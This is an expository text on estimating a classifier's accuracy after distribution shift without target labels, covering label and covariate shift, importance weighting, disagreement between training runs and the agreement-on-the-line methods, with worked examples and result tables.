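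Lee and colleagues developed a more precise procedure for label shift, which estimates the average over the target distribution of any known function of input and label, such as a fixed classifier's error. The procedure starts with a guess at the label weights, uses it to compute an estimate that converges to the true weights as the data grow, and can repeat this step to improve the estimate. In large samples, the final result has the smallest variance that a broad class of estimators can achieve. The procedure also handles numerical labels. The added precision reduces only sampling error, and does not help if the inputs within each class have changed.

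Source labels may be a biased sample. Hospitals, for instance, often learn the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this and for covariate shift together. Besides the usual weight, each labelled patient gets a second weight, equal to 1 divided by the probability that a patient with those features has a label. If doctors tested half of the patients with certain features, each tested patient counts twice. Ulichney and Coston combine the weights with a model of the expected loss at each input. In experiments on intensive-care records, their estimates followed the true target loss more closely than estimates that corrected for only one of the problems. But they acknowledge that the data can't be used to directly test either the covariate shift assumption or the assumption that doctors' choices depend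 only on recorded features.

### Overlapping support

Importance weighting can only reweight existing examples, so under covariate shift every kind of input in the target distribution must also occur in the source distribution. Suppose that 30% of target patches have a staining never seen at the original hospitals, and that the weighted estimate of error on the other 70% is 10%. The overall target error could then be anywhere from 7% to 37%. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, calls the general form of this requirement a rather strong assumption.

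Weak overlap is also a problem. Suppose half of the target inputs are of a kind that makes up only 1% of 5,000 source examples. Those 50 examples each have a weight of 50, while the others have weights of about 0.5. A common rule of thumb divides the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the weighted sample is about as informative as 200 unweighted examples. Ulichney and Coston therefore assume that the ratio of target to source probability never exceeds a fixed limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) handles ratios without such a limit, but it aims to train a predictor for the target distribution, not to evaluate an existing one.

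Source and target distributions of images often overlap poorly. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the images almost always revealed the hospital system, so nearly every source radiograph would have a weight near zero, and a few ambiguous ones would determine the estimate.

Garg and colleagues suggest calculating the weights from a summary of the input that contains everything relevant to the label. For tissue patches, the summary might describe the cells and leave out the colour of the stain. Patches from two hospitals could then overlap even if their stains differ. But the weights give the right error only if the classifier's mistakes also don't depend on what the summary leaves out. If the new hospital uses a darker stain that misleads the classifier, the classifier would make more mistakes there on the same kinds of cells, and the weights wouldn't account for them.

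Overlap is easier to satisfy under label shift, because it only requires every target class to occur in the source data. A disease that appears at the target hospital but not in the source data would violate it.

### When both kinds of change occur together

*A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives an example in which half of the patients are over 40. A disease affects 40% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones in the source data, and 50% and 10% in the target data. Overall, 30% of patients have the disease in both datasets, so someone who assumed label shift and knew the correct share would give every patient a weight of 1 and predict no change in error. But if the classifier misses 40% of the sick older patients and 10% of the sick younger ones, and raises no false alarms, its error rises from 9% to 10.5%.

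This case can be solved if symptoms within each combination of age and disease stay the same. One can then apply the label-shift calculation to each age group separately and average the results, weighted by group size. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that this identifies the target error. The developer has to know which groups matter and have data that record them.

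Chen and colleagues try to find the relevant features automatically. They assume *sparse joint shift*, in which the labels and a few features change together, while the other features keep the same distribution given the labels and those few features. Their method, SEES, looks for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and that make the distribution of source inputs match that of the target inputs. These weights are unique only if the remaining features differ enough between classes.

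One test of SEES used COVID-19 data to simulate a variant that affects older people more. The positive rate was 40% in both age groups in the source data. In the target data it was 80% for older people and 50% for younger ones. The classifier's accuracy differed by 15.5 points between source and target. A label-shift method estimated the gap at 26.3 points, a covariate-shift method at 1.6, and SEES at 16.7. The simulation satisfied SEES's assumption by construction, so the result mainly shows how inaccurate the other methods can be when their assumptions fail.

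Chen and colleagues also used real shifts between US states and between years. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated accuracy gaps, in percentage points, for the two versions of SEES.

| Dataset | SEES, continuous version | SEES, discrete version | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
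| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The advantage is smaller here, and on the insurance data the label-shift method did slightly better than the discrete version of SEES.

A broader assumption about the shift allows more possible values for the error. Tasche studies *factorizable joint shift*, in which an example's weight is the product of a factor that depends on its input and a factor that depends on its label. Any sequence of covariate and label shifts has this form. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) concluded that the data do not fully determine such a shift without target labels or further assumptions.

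The medical test shows how much freedom remains. Let r be the label factor for sick patients divided by the one for healthy patients. The odds of disease at each test result are then r times what they were in the source data. With 84% positive results, the target error is:

0.84/(3r + 1) + 0.16r/(r + 7)

Setting r = 1 gives covariate shift and an error of 23%, while r = 9 gives label shift and an error of 12%. But every positive value of r fits the observations, so the error can be anything from 11.8% to just under 84%.

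Faults in recording the data also complicate the problem. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded activity may fall because users have become less active, or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros. In the second case, the users are as likely to stay as before, but importance weighting treats them like users who have stopped listening.

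Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared importance weighting with *optimal transport*, which pairs each new record with a labelled source record and assumes the label has not changed. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

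| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the cause it assumes. When both causes were present, assuming no change was more accurate than either method.

### What remains possible

The proposition concerns arbitrary classifiers, but a particular classifier's error may be identifiable even when the target conditional is not. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the inputs of each class follow a bell curve. Their claim that covariate shift and label shift imply different errors for every classifier in this example is too strong, because their derivation contains a sign error. If the source classes are equally common and the classifier puts its cutoff midway between the two curves,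 it is wrong equally often on both classes. Its error therefore stays the same under label shift, which changes only the class proportions, and by symmetry under the corresponding covariate shift. A developer who knew that one of the two assumptions held could determine this classifier's error without knowing which one.

Assumptions can also be useful without determining the error exactly. If medical experts could guarantee that the odds of disease at each test result had at most doubled or halved, r would be between 0.5 and 2, and the target error in the example would be between 15.6% and 34.7%. This range is wide, but it would rule out an error of 12% or 50%.

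Different data can replace some assumptions. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* uses two unlabelled target sets with different class proportions and does not need to assume a type of shift. It does assume that the inputs within each class are distributed the same way in both sets, and it is designed to train a classifier, not to estimate the error of an existing one.

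The result also does not rule out accurate estimates on many real shifts. Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence in the same paper as their proposition, and reported that it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods in their experiments. They accept that it, like any method, must fail on some shifts. Their proof implies that every such estimate depends on an assumption, stated or not. A developer who knows the assumption can at least consider whether it is plausible at the new hospital.

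## Why does disagreement between two training runs match test error?

Two classifiers that each have an error of 20% can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of inputs. But if they are the same neural network trained twice, they usually disagree on close to 20% of new inputs from the source distribution. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, call this match surprising. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks.) The best explanation so far is that the training runs, taken together, are calibrated. If they were also calibrated on a target distribution, their disagreement would give the target error without any labels.

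### Co-validation

Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, proposed splitting the labelled data into halves, training a classifier on each half, and counting how often the two disagree on unlabelled inputs. They analysed tasks with two classes. Let e(x) be the fraction of all the classifiers the training procedure could produce that are wrong on input x. Two independently trained classifiers disagree on x when one is right and the other wrong, which has a probability of 2e(x)(1 − e(x)). Averaging over inputs gives:

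expected disagreement = 2 × (average of e(x) − average of e(x)²)

The average of the squares is unknown, but it can't be smaller than the square of the average. Writing d for the expected disagreement, we get:

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ expected error ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If d is 32%, the square root is 0.6, and the expected error is between 20% and 80%. The triangle inequality alone would give a lower limit of only 16%. The upper limit is rarely useful because it is never below 50%. Madani and colleagues note that disagreement can be low even when error is high, for example when a training procedure always produces the same constant classifier.

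They therefore used the lower limit as an estimate, or the training error if that was higher. They tested this estimate on support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, in eight tasks, four of which involved sorting documents by topic. When the training examples were a random sample, the estimate was too low on every dataset. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest, was more accurate.

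The result was different for *active learning*, in which a program chooses examples for people to label and tends to pick hard ones. Cross-validation overestimated the error because it tested the classifiers on those hard examples. Disagreement on ordinary unlabelled inputs gave a much better estimate on every dataset. This is an early example of disagreement predicting error on a distribution that differs from the training data. But the new inputs were easier than the training examples, whereas a hospital worries about harder ones.

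### Networks trained on separate data

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found a much closer relation between disagreement and error. They trained pairs of classifiers on separate samples until each fitted all its training labels. The two then agreed with each other on test inputs about as often as either agreed with the true labels. This was true for ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. It was also true for kernel methods, and for decision trees on 92 smaller tasks, even when the classifiers had high error.

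Suppose two classifiers are each right on half of the inputs in a ten-class task. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would both be right on 25% of inputs and make the same mistake on just under 3%, so they would agree on about 28%. If they shared most of their mistakes, they would agree on far more than 50%. In the experiments, such pairs agreed on about 50%.

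Nakkiran and Bansal connect this with the way networks reproduce errors in their training labels. In one experiment, a network learned to separate animals from objects using training data in which 30% of the cats were labelled "object". After fitting all its training labels, the network classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, while its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected. Its predictions resembled random draws from the distribution of labels rather than the most likely label for each picture. If a second network behaves the same way, the first network should match its predictions as often as it matches the labels.

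The test labels in this argument contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. If every run had a 30% chance of calling a given cat an object, independently of the others, two runs would disagree on 42% of cats. Each run would also disagree with 42% of the cats' test labels if they were similarly noisy, but it would misclassify only 30% of the cats. Disagreement can therefore overstate the true error of a network that has memorised wrong labels.

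Nakkiran and Bansal tested and rejected a simpler explanation, that every run is right on easy inputs and guesses at random on hard ones. If that were true, disagreement would equal error on each input, because a random guess matches another random guess as often as it matches the true label. They found that disagreement is higher than error on some inputs and lower on others, and that the differences cancel out only when averaged over inputs. They left the reason for this as an open problem. They also warned that the match gets worse on inputs from other distributions, which makes it less useful for estimating error there.

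### Networks trained on the same data

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the two networks can be trained on the same data. This makes the method more practical, because splitting the data gives an estimate for networks trained on only half the labels. A developer can instead train two copies of a classifier on all the labelled data, with different random seeds, and count how often they disagree on unlabelled inputs.

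Most of the experiments used ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Jiang and colleagues also tested simpler convolutional networks and fully connected ones. They varied settings such as network width, learning rate and batch size, and trained until the networks fitted all or nearly all their training labels. For each combination of settings, they trained two networks that differed in starting weights, order of training examples, training data, or both training data and starting weights.

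Test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when the two runs used different training data, and 1 to 1.3 times when they used the same data. Runs on the same data share more of their mistakes, so their disagreement tends to underestimate error.

The table gives averages over 100 ResNet18 networks for each type of difference, with 10,000 training examples. All figures are percentages.

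| What differed between runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Data | 34.1 | 35.4 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| Starting weights | 33.7 | 30.7 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
| Order of examples | 33.5 | 30.2 | 67.9 | 58.8 |

When both runs used the same training data, disagreement was about 3 points lower than test error on CIFAR-10 and 9 points lower on CIFAR-100. Disagreement and test error also differed noticeably for fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, but were close when the networks were trained on only 2,000 examples.

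Jiang and colleagues also measured how well disagreement tracks differences in error between networks with different settings. On CIFAR-10, R², the share of the variation in error explained by a straight-line fit, was between 0.94 and 1.00. These figures combine networks trained with and without *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of the training images. Within one of these groups, R² was as low as 0.73. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, was as low as 0.58, so disagreement put about 79% of pairs of networks in the right order. For estimating error, it matters more that disagreement is close to error than that the two are correlated, because a developer without labels can't find the slope of the line relating them.

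One pair of runs gives a fairly good estimate of test error. In a CIFAR-10 experiment where the runs had different starting weights, the gap between test error and disagreement averaged 11.2% of the mean of the two for a single pair. Averaging the disagreement over four pairs reduced this to 3.4%.

Unlike RATT, this method leaves the training data unchanged and works for networks that fit every training label, where RATT's bound would be vacuous. But it gives an estimate rather than a bound, and its accuracy depends on calibration.

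### How calibration produces the match

Jiang and colleagues call the match the *Generalization Disagreement Equality* (GDE). A training procedure satisfies the GDE on a given distribution if:

expected disagreement between two runs = expected error of one run

The expectations are averages over all the runs the procedure could produce, so the equality may not hold for a particular pair of runs. The explanation uses the *vote share* of a class on an input, which is the fraction of all possible runs that predict that class.

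Take a two-class task in which the votes split 80% to 20% on every input. Two random runs disagree when the first votes with the majority and the second with the minority, or the other way round:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

If the votes are calibrated, the majority label is right on 80% of the inputs. On these inputs, 20% of the runs are wrong. On the remaining 20% of inputs, where the majority label is wrong, 80% of the runs are wrong. The expected error of one run is therefore:

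0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The two calculations are the same because the true label is distributed like the prediction of one more training run. In this example, the equality holds on average even though it fails on every input. The disagreement rate is 32% on every input, while the error is 20% on some inputs and 80% on others.

If the majority label is right only 60% of the time, the runs still disagree on 32% of inputs, but the expected error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. The error could range from 20%, if the majority were always right, to 80%, if it were always wrong. Madani and colleagues derived these same limits for a disagreement rate of 32%. The error would be 32% if the votes were calibrated, but we can't tell from the unlabelled data whether they are.

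The 32% is the error of a typical single run. In the calibrated case, the majority vote would have an error of 20%, so disagreement would overestimate its error.

### The proof for any number of classes

The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration. For each possible vote share v, let T(v) be the probability that the true class has that share. Let N(v) be the average number of classes per input that have it. The votes satisfy *class-aggregated calibration* if, for every v:

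T(v) = v × N(v)

Suppose we collect every pair of an input and a class that received 30% of the votes for that input. The class should be the true one in 30% of these pairs. An input can appear more than once, because several classes may each receive 30% of its votes.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a shorter proof than the original. It compares the vote share of the true class with the vote share of the class that a randomly chosen run predicts. If the true class has share v, a random run is wrong with probability 1 − v. If the class that one run predicts has share v, a second run disagrees with probability 1 − v. So:

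expected error = 1 − (average vote share of the true class)

expected disagreement = 1 − (average vote share of the predicted class)

If a class has vote share v, a random run predicts it with probability v, so the chance that the run's predicted class has share v is v × N(v). Under class-aggregated calibration, this equals T(v) for every v. The vote shares of the predicted class and the true class therefore have the same distribution and the same average, which proves the GDE.

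When calibration is imperfect, the deviations add up to the *class-aggregated calibration error*:

calibration error = sum over v of |T(v) − v × N(v)|

(If the vote share can take a continuous range of values, an integral replaces the sum.) The gap between expected error and expected disagreement is the absolute value of the sum of (1 − v) × (T(v) − v × N(v)). Since 1 − v is never more than 1, it follows that:

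|expected error − expected disagreement| ≤ calibration error

In the example where the majority label is right 60% of the time, the calibration error is |0.6 − 0.8| + |0.4 − 0.2| = 0.4, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 40 points. The actual gap is 12. The bound was also loose in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, the gaps of 1.2 to 3.3 points in the table above correspond to calibration errors of 0.04 to 0.10. On CIFAR-100, runs with different starting weights had a gap of 8.7 points and a calibration error of 0.38. Runs that shared their training data had larger gaps and larger calibration errors than runs that did not, as the theory would suggest.

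The more common measure of calibration checks only the class with the most votes, which isn't enough for the theorem. Suppose that three classes receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the votes on every input, and that the true class has the most votes on half of the inputs and the fewest on the other half. The top class is perfectly calibrated, but the disagreement rate is 62% and the error is 65%.

Calibration is sufficient for the GDE but not necessary. Jiang and colleagues show this with a two-class example, adapted here to tumour patches. On half of the patches, 10% of the runs vote "tumour", and on the other half, 20% do. The expected disagreement between two runs is therefore 25%. If the actual tumour rates in the two groups are 10% and 20%, the votes are calibrated and the expected error is also 25%. If the rates are instead 25% and 0%, the votes are miscalibrated, but the error is still 25%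 because the gaps between error and disagreement in the two groups cancel out.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

The theorem attributes the match to calibration but doesn't explain why training runs should be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments showing that groups of separately trained networks tend to be well calibrated, even though single networks are usually overconfident. They confirmed that groups of their own networks were well calibrated, using votes and the class-aggregated definition.

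It is also unclear why changing the random seed has nearly the same effect as changing the data. Runs with the same data ordering but different starting weights behave much like runs with different orderings, which counts against the idea that the examples used in the first few training steps largely decide the result. Jiang and colleagues think a more promising explanation is that different starting weights lead networks to rely on different features of the same data. For example, one run might detect tumours mainly by the shape of cell nuclei and another by how densely the cells are packed, so the two would make partly different mistakes.

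Another open question is why a single pair of runs is enough. The theorem is about averages over all runs, and a group of only two is badly calibrated. The only possible vote shares are 0%, 50% and 100%, so any class that both runs predict gets 100% confidence. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error was over 0.42 for groups of two networks and at most about 0.10 for groups of 100. A single pair works because the disagreement rate varies little from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of why this variation is so small.

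### Tests on other distributions

The theorem applies to any distribution on which the votes are calibrated, including a target distribution. Jiang and colleagues tested this with PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. They started with ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, then trained five pairs on each type of image and tested them on all four. The two networks in a pair shared the training data but differed in the starting weights of the final layer, the order of the examples and the random alterations to the images.

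Each cell of the table gives the error followed by the disagreement rate, in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on art | Tested on cartoons | Tested on photographs | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 5.2 / 6.9 | 32.3 / 25.2 | 5.1 / 5.9 | 38.7 / 36.4 |
| Cartoons | 25.6 / 25.3 | 3.0 / 3.8 | 13.6 / 13.3 | 26.7 / 24.0 |
| Photographs | 33.2 / 26.5 | 67.2 / 21.0 | 2.5 / 3.2 | 71.8 / 25.0 |
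| Sketches | 51.9 / 41.4 | 30.6 / 25.6 | 52.0 / 29.1 | 4.4 / 4.6 |

Some of these estimates are very good. Networks trained on cartoons had an error of 25.6% on art and disagreed on 25.3% of it. Jiang and colleagues count three of the twelve shifts as failures: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. In the other nine, the gap between disagreement and error averaged about 4 percentage points, but reached 10 for networks trained on sketches and tested on art.

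Networks trained on photographs mislabelled 67.2% of cartoons, but pairs of them disagreed on only 21.0%, so both networks in an average pair must have given the same wrong label to at least 46% of the cartoons. Their calibration error was 1.07, compared with 0.11 for networks trained on cartoons and tested on art.

The disagreement rate does not show which estimates are bad. Five of the shifts had disagreement rates between 24% and 26%, but their errors ranged from 25.6% to 71.8%. Disagreement was also lower than error in eleven of the twelve shifts, so most of the mistakes were underestimates, which are the harmful kind.

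Networks that started from the same ImageNet features often satisfied the GDE better than networks trained from random starting weights, even though we might expect shared features to make them share more mistakes. When trained on cartoons and tested on art, the networks with random starting weights had an error of 69.1% and a disagreement rate of 41.9%. So how closely disagreement matches test error under shift depends on how the developer trains the networks as well as on the two distributions.

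### Kirsch and Gal's criticism

Kirsch and Gal argue that using the theory to estimate error without labels is circular. The theorem requires calibration on the distribution of interest, and measuring calibration there takes labels. A hospital that labelled random patches to check its networks' calibration could use the same labels to measure their error directly. Without labels, it would have to assume that calibration carries over from the source distribution.

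They tested that assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using CINIC-10 as the target data. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 images with downsized ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They began with the inputs on which the networks disagreed least and gradually added those on which they disagreed more. Three measures of calibration error, including the class-aggregated one, got worse as these inputs were added, even on the CIFAR-10 test set. Calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10, and the same pattern appeared on ImageNet and PACS. The theorem's bound is therefore loosest when disagreement is high, which is when a developer most needs to know the error.

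Kirsch and Gal suggest that this is because the disagreement rate combines two kinds of uncertainty. Votes can split because an input is ambiguous, as when a blurred picture could show a cat or a dog. Training data contain similar cases, so the votes on them may be well calibrated. Votes can also split because an input is unlike anything in the training data, and then there is little reason to expect the vote shares to match the label frequencies. This second kind of uncertainty becomes more common after a shift.

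The same experiments also give some support for using disagreement to estimate error. As calibration got worse, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the empirical regularity is real but that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it. A constant gap would be easier to correct than an unpredictable one, although a developer would still need labels or a further assumption to find its size. Agreement-on-the-line, for example, assumes that source and target data follow nearly the same line and uses many models to fit it.

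The two papers disagree less than this criticism might suggest. Jiang and colleagues claim that calibration implies the GDE on any distribution, and that their networks were nearly calibrated on data from the source distribution. They describe the PACS results as preliminary and say that the GDE holds only for certain shifts. In the final version of their paper, which they revised after reading a draft of the criticism, they acknowledge that checking calibration in an unfamiliar setting would require labels, which would defeat the purpose of the method. They still think that calibration can probably be assumed when there is no shift. Their experiments support this for standard image datasets, but a developer in that situation can also use a labelled holdout set, which provides a guarantee.

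On a target distribution, a high disagreement rate is more informative than a low one, because it guarantees a high average error even if the votes are not calibrated. A low rate may only mean that both runs make the same mistakes, as the networks trained on photographs did with cartoons. Other methods estimate error using only one network. Kirsch and Gal point out that one of these, Average Thresholded Confidence, was more accurate than the GDE in Garg and colleagues' tests on shifted data.

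## Can agreement across many models predict accuracy after a shift?

Two training runs can agree on a target distribution far more often than they are correct, and a developer can't measure the gap without labels. A developer with many models can measure how agreement changes between source and target data, and assume that accuracy changes in the same way. On many benchmark shifts, this gives estimates within about two percentage points of the true accuracy. It works badly on others, including the tumour data, and developers can detect only some of these failures from unlabelled data.

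### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and measured each model's accuracy on source and target test data. They plotted each model as a point, with source accuracy on the horizontal axis and target accuracy on the vertical axis. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line other than the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. The models lost accuracy on the target data, but by an amount predictable from their source accuracy.

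One target was CIFAR-10.2, a test set that other researchers made by repeating the procedure behind CIFAR-10. The line fit the results of 1,060 models with an R² of 0.997. R² was 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images taken some years after the training images. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same lines as neural networks. Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the data moved it along the line but not away from it.

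The lines are straight only after a transformation. The *probit* of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale the line is:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Suppose that the slope a is 0.9, the intercept b is −0.5, and a model has a source accuracy of 90%. The probit of 0.9 is 1.28, and 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.65. The area under the standard normal curve to the left of 0.65 is 0.74, so the predicted target accuracy is about 74%. With the same slope and intercept, a model with 99% source accuracy is predicted to lose 5 points, falling to 94%, while one with 70% is predicted to lose 21, falling to 49%.

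Fitting this line requires target labels, because the height of each point is a model's accuracy on the target data. A developer who had those labels could measure accuracy directly, without the line.

### Why accuracy might follow a line

Miller and colleagues derive the line in a simple model. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The inputs of class y scatter around a centre yμ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ is a weight vector of length 1. Its source accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so the probit of that accuracy is θ·μ/σ, the signal-to-noise ratio along θ.

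The shift moves the centres from yμ to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and multiplies the noise by γ. Substituting the new values gives:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it, so the last term is close to zero. Good and bad classifiers therefore all lie near one line with slope α/γ.

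The derivation also requires the noise to grow by the same factor in every direction, which suggests that the line should break when it doesn't. To test this, Miller and colleagues added two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.93 with noise that varied across pixels in the same pattern as the images, and 0.44 with noise that was equal in all directions.

The classifier must also have no information about Δ, but a model pretrained on other data may have some. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. On the satellite images, both kinds followed the same line. *Test-time adaptation*, in which a developer adjusts a trained model using unlabelled target inputs, deliberately gives the model information about Δ. A line fitted to unadapted models therefore may not apply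 to adapted ones, and a developer should measure agreement again after adapting them.

The model omits a lot, including an intercept for its line. The strong fits in the table below have intercepts between −0.16 and −0.31.

### Agreement follows nearly the same line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted pairs of networks instead of single ones, with each pair's source agreement on the horizontal axis and its target agreement on the vertical axis. Measuring agreement requires no target labels. Where target accuracy was linear in source accuracy, target agreement was also linear in source agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

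| Target data | Accuracy line: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement line: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new test set) | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new test set) | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 (new test set) | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.995 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.996 |
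| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.974 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.974 |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| Tumour patches | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |

The match does not follow from the Generalization Disagreement Equality, which concerns runs of a single training procedure. Baek and colleagues paired networks of different designs, and also different stages of one training run, and for most of these pairs the agreement rate did not equal the average accuracy. The match requires only that, on the probit scale, the gap between a pair's average accuracy and its agreement be *a* times as large on the target data as on the source data. The gap on the source data can be any size.

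Only neural networks behaved this way. For other types of model, such as random forests, agreement often followed a line too, but its slope and intercept differed from those of the accuracy line. Nobody has a full explanation for the difference.

### From agreement to an estimate

Baek and colleagues turn the finding into two algorithms. The simpler one, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data that it was not trained on.
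2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on those source inputs and on the unlabelled target inputs.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits, and find the a and b that fit them best by least squares.
4. For each network, multiply the probit of its source accuracy by a, add b, and convert the result back to an accuracy.

ALine-S uses the target agreements only to fit the line. ALine-D also takes account of how far each pair lies from it. If accuracy and agreement share a line, the intercept cancels out, and for any two networks A and B:

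average probit of target accuracy = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × (average probit of source accuracy − Φ⁻¹(source agreement))

Every term on the right-hand side is measurable. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so n networks give n(n − 1)/2 equations for n unknown target accuracies. ALine-D fits the accuracies to all the equations, again by least squares. It needs at least three networks, because two networks give one equation for two unknowns.

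Suppose A and B have source accuracies of 90% and 85% and agree on 86% of source inputs, and the line again has a = 0.9 and b = −0.5. The line predicts that they will agree on about 68% of target inputs, but they agree on only 66%. The average source probit is 1.159, the probit of 86% is 1.080, and the probit of 66% is 0.412. The equation gives 0.412 + 0.9 × (1.159 − 1.080) = 0.483, or a target accuracy of about 69%. ALine-S does not account for the shortfall in agreement and would give about 71%. If every pair lay exactly on the line, the two algorithms would give identical estimates.

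### How accurate the estimates were

Baek and colleagues tested the algorithms on 467 networks for CIFAR-10, 49 for ImageNet, 161 for the satellite images, 269 for the tumour patches, 157 for the wildlife photographs and 36 for RxRx1, a set of cell images from different laboratory batches. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The last two columns are for Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which uses one network's confidence, and a method that takes the agreement between two networks directly as their accuracy.

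| Target data | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.97 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered colour saturation | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| Satellite images | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
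| Cell images | 0.52 | 0.27 | 2.97 | 8.69 |
| Tumour patches | 8.31 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6.01 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

On the first eight shifts, where the lines fit well, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 1.5 points and ATC's by 1.9. ALine-D is much more accurate than taking agreement as accuracy, but only slightly more accurate than ATC. Much of its improvement over ATC comes from poor networks, for which ATC is least reliable, so a hospital that wants to evaluate only its best network might gain little by using ALine-D instead. ALine-D also did better than ATC on the last two shifts, but on the wildlife photographs another simple baseline, the network's average confidence, did slightly better still, with an error of 4.46 points.

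Although these collections are large, fewer than 15 networks were generally enough where the lines matched. A developer can also compare copies of one network saved at different points during training, which gave errors in predicted accuracy of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

ALine-S probably tends to overestimate accuracy after a shift, which is the harmful direction. In all six strong fits in the earlier table, the agreement line is above the accuracy line at a source accuracy of 80%. The gap is mostly small, but on CIFAR-10.2, ALine-S would estimate 87.6% for a network with a source accuracy of 95%, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

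### The agreement fit as a check

Most methods provide no way to tell when they fail. Baek and colleagues propose trusting the estimates only if the agreement points lie on a line. In their experiments, linear fits were weak for accuracy on the same shifts as for agreement.

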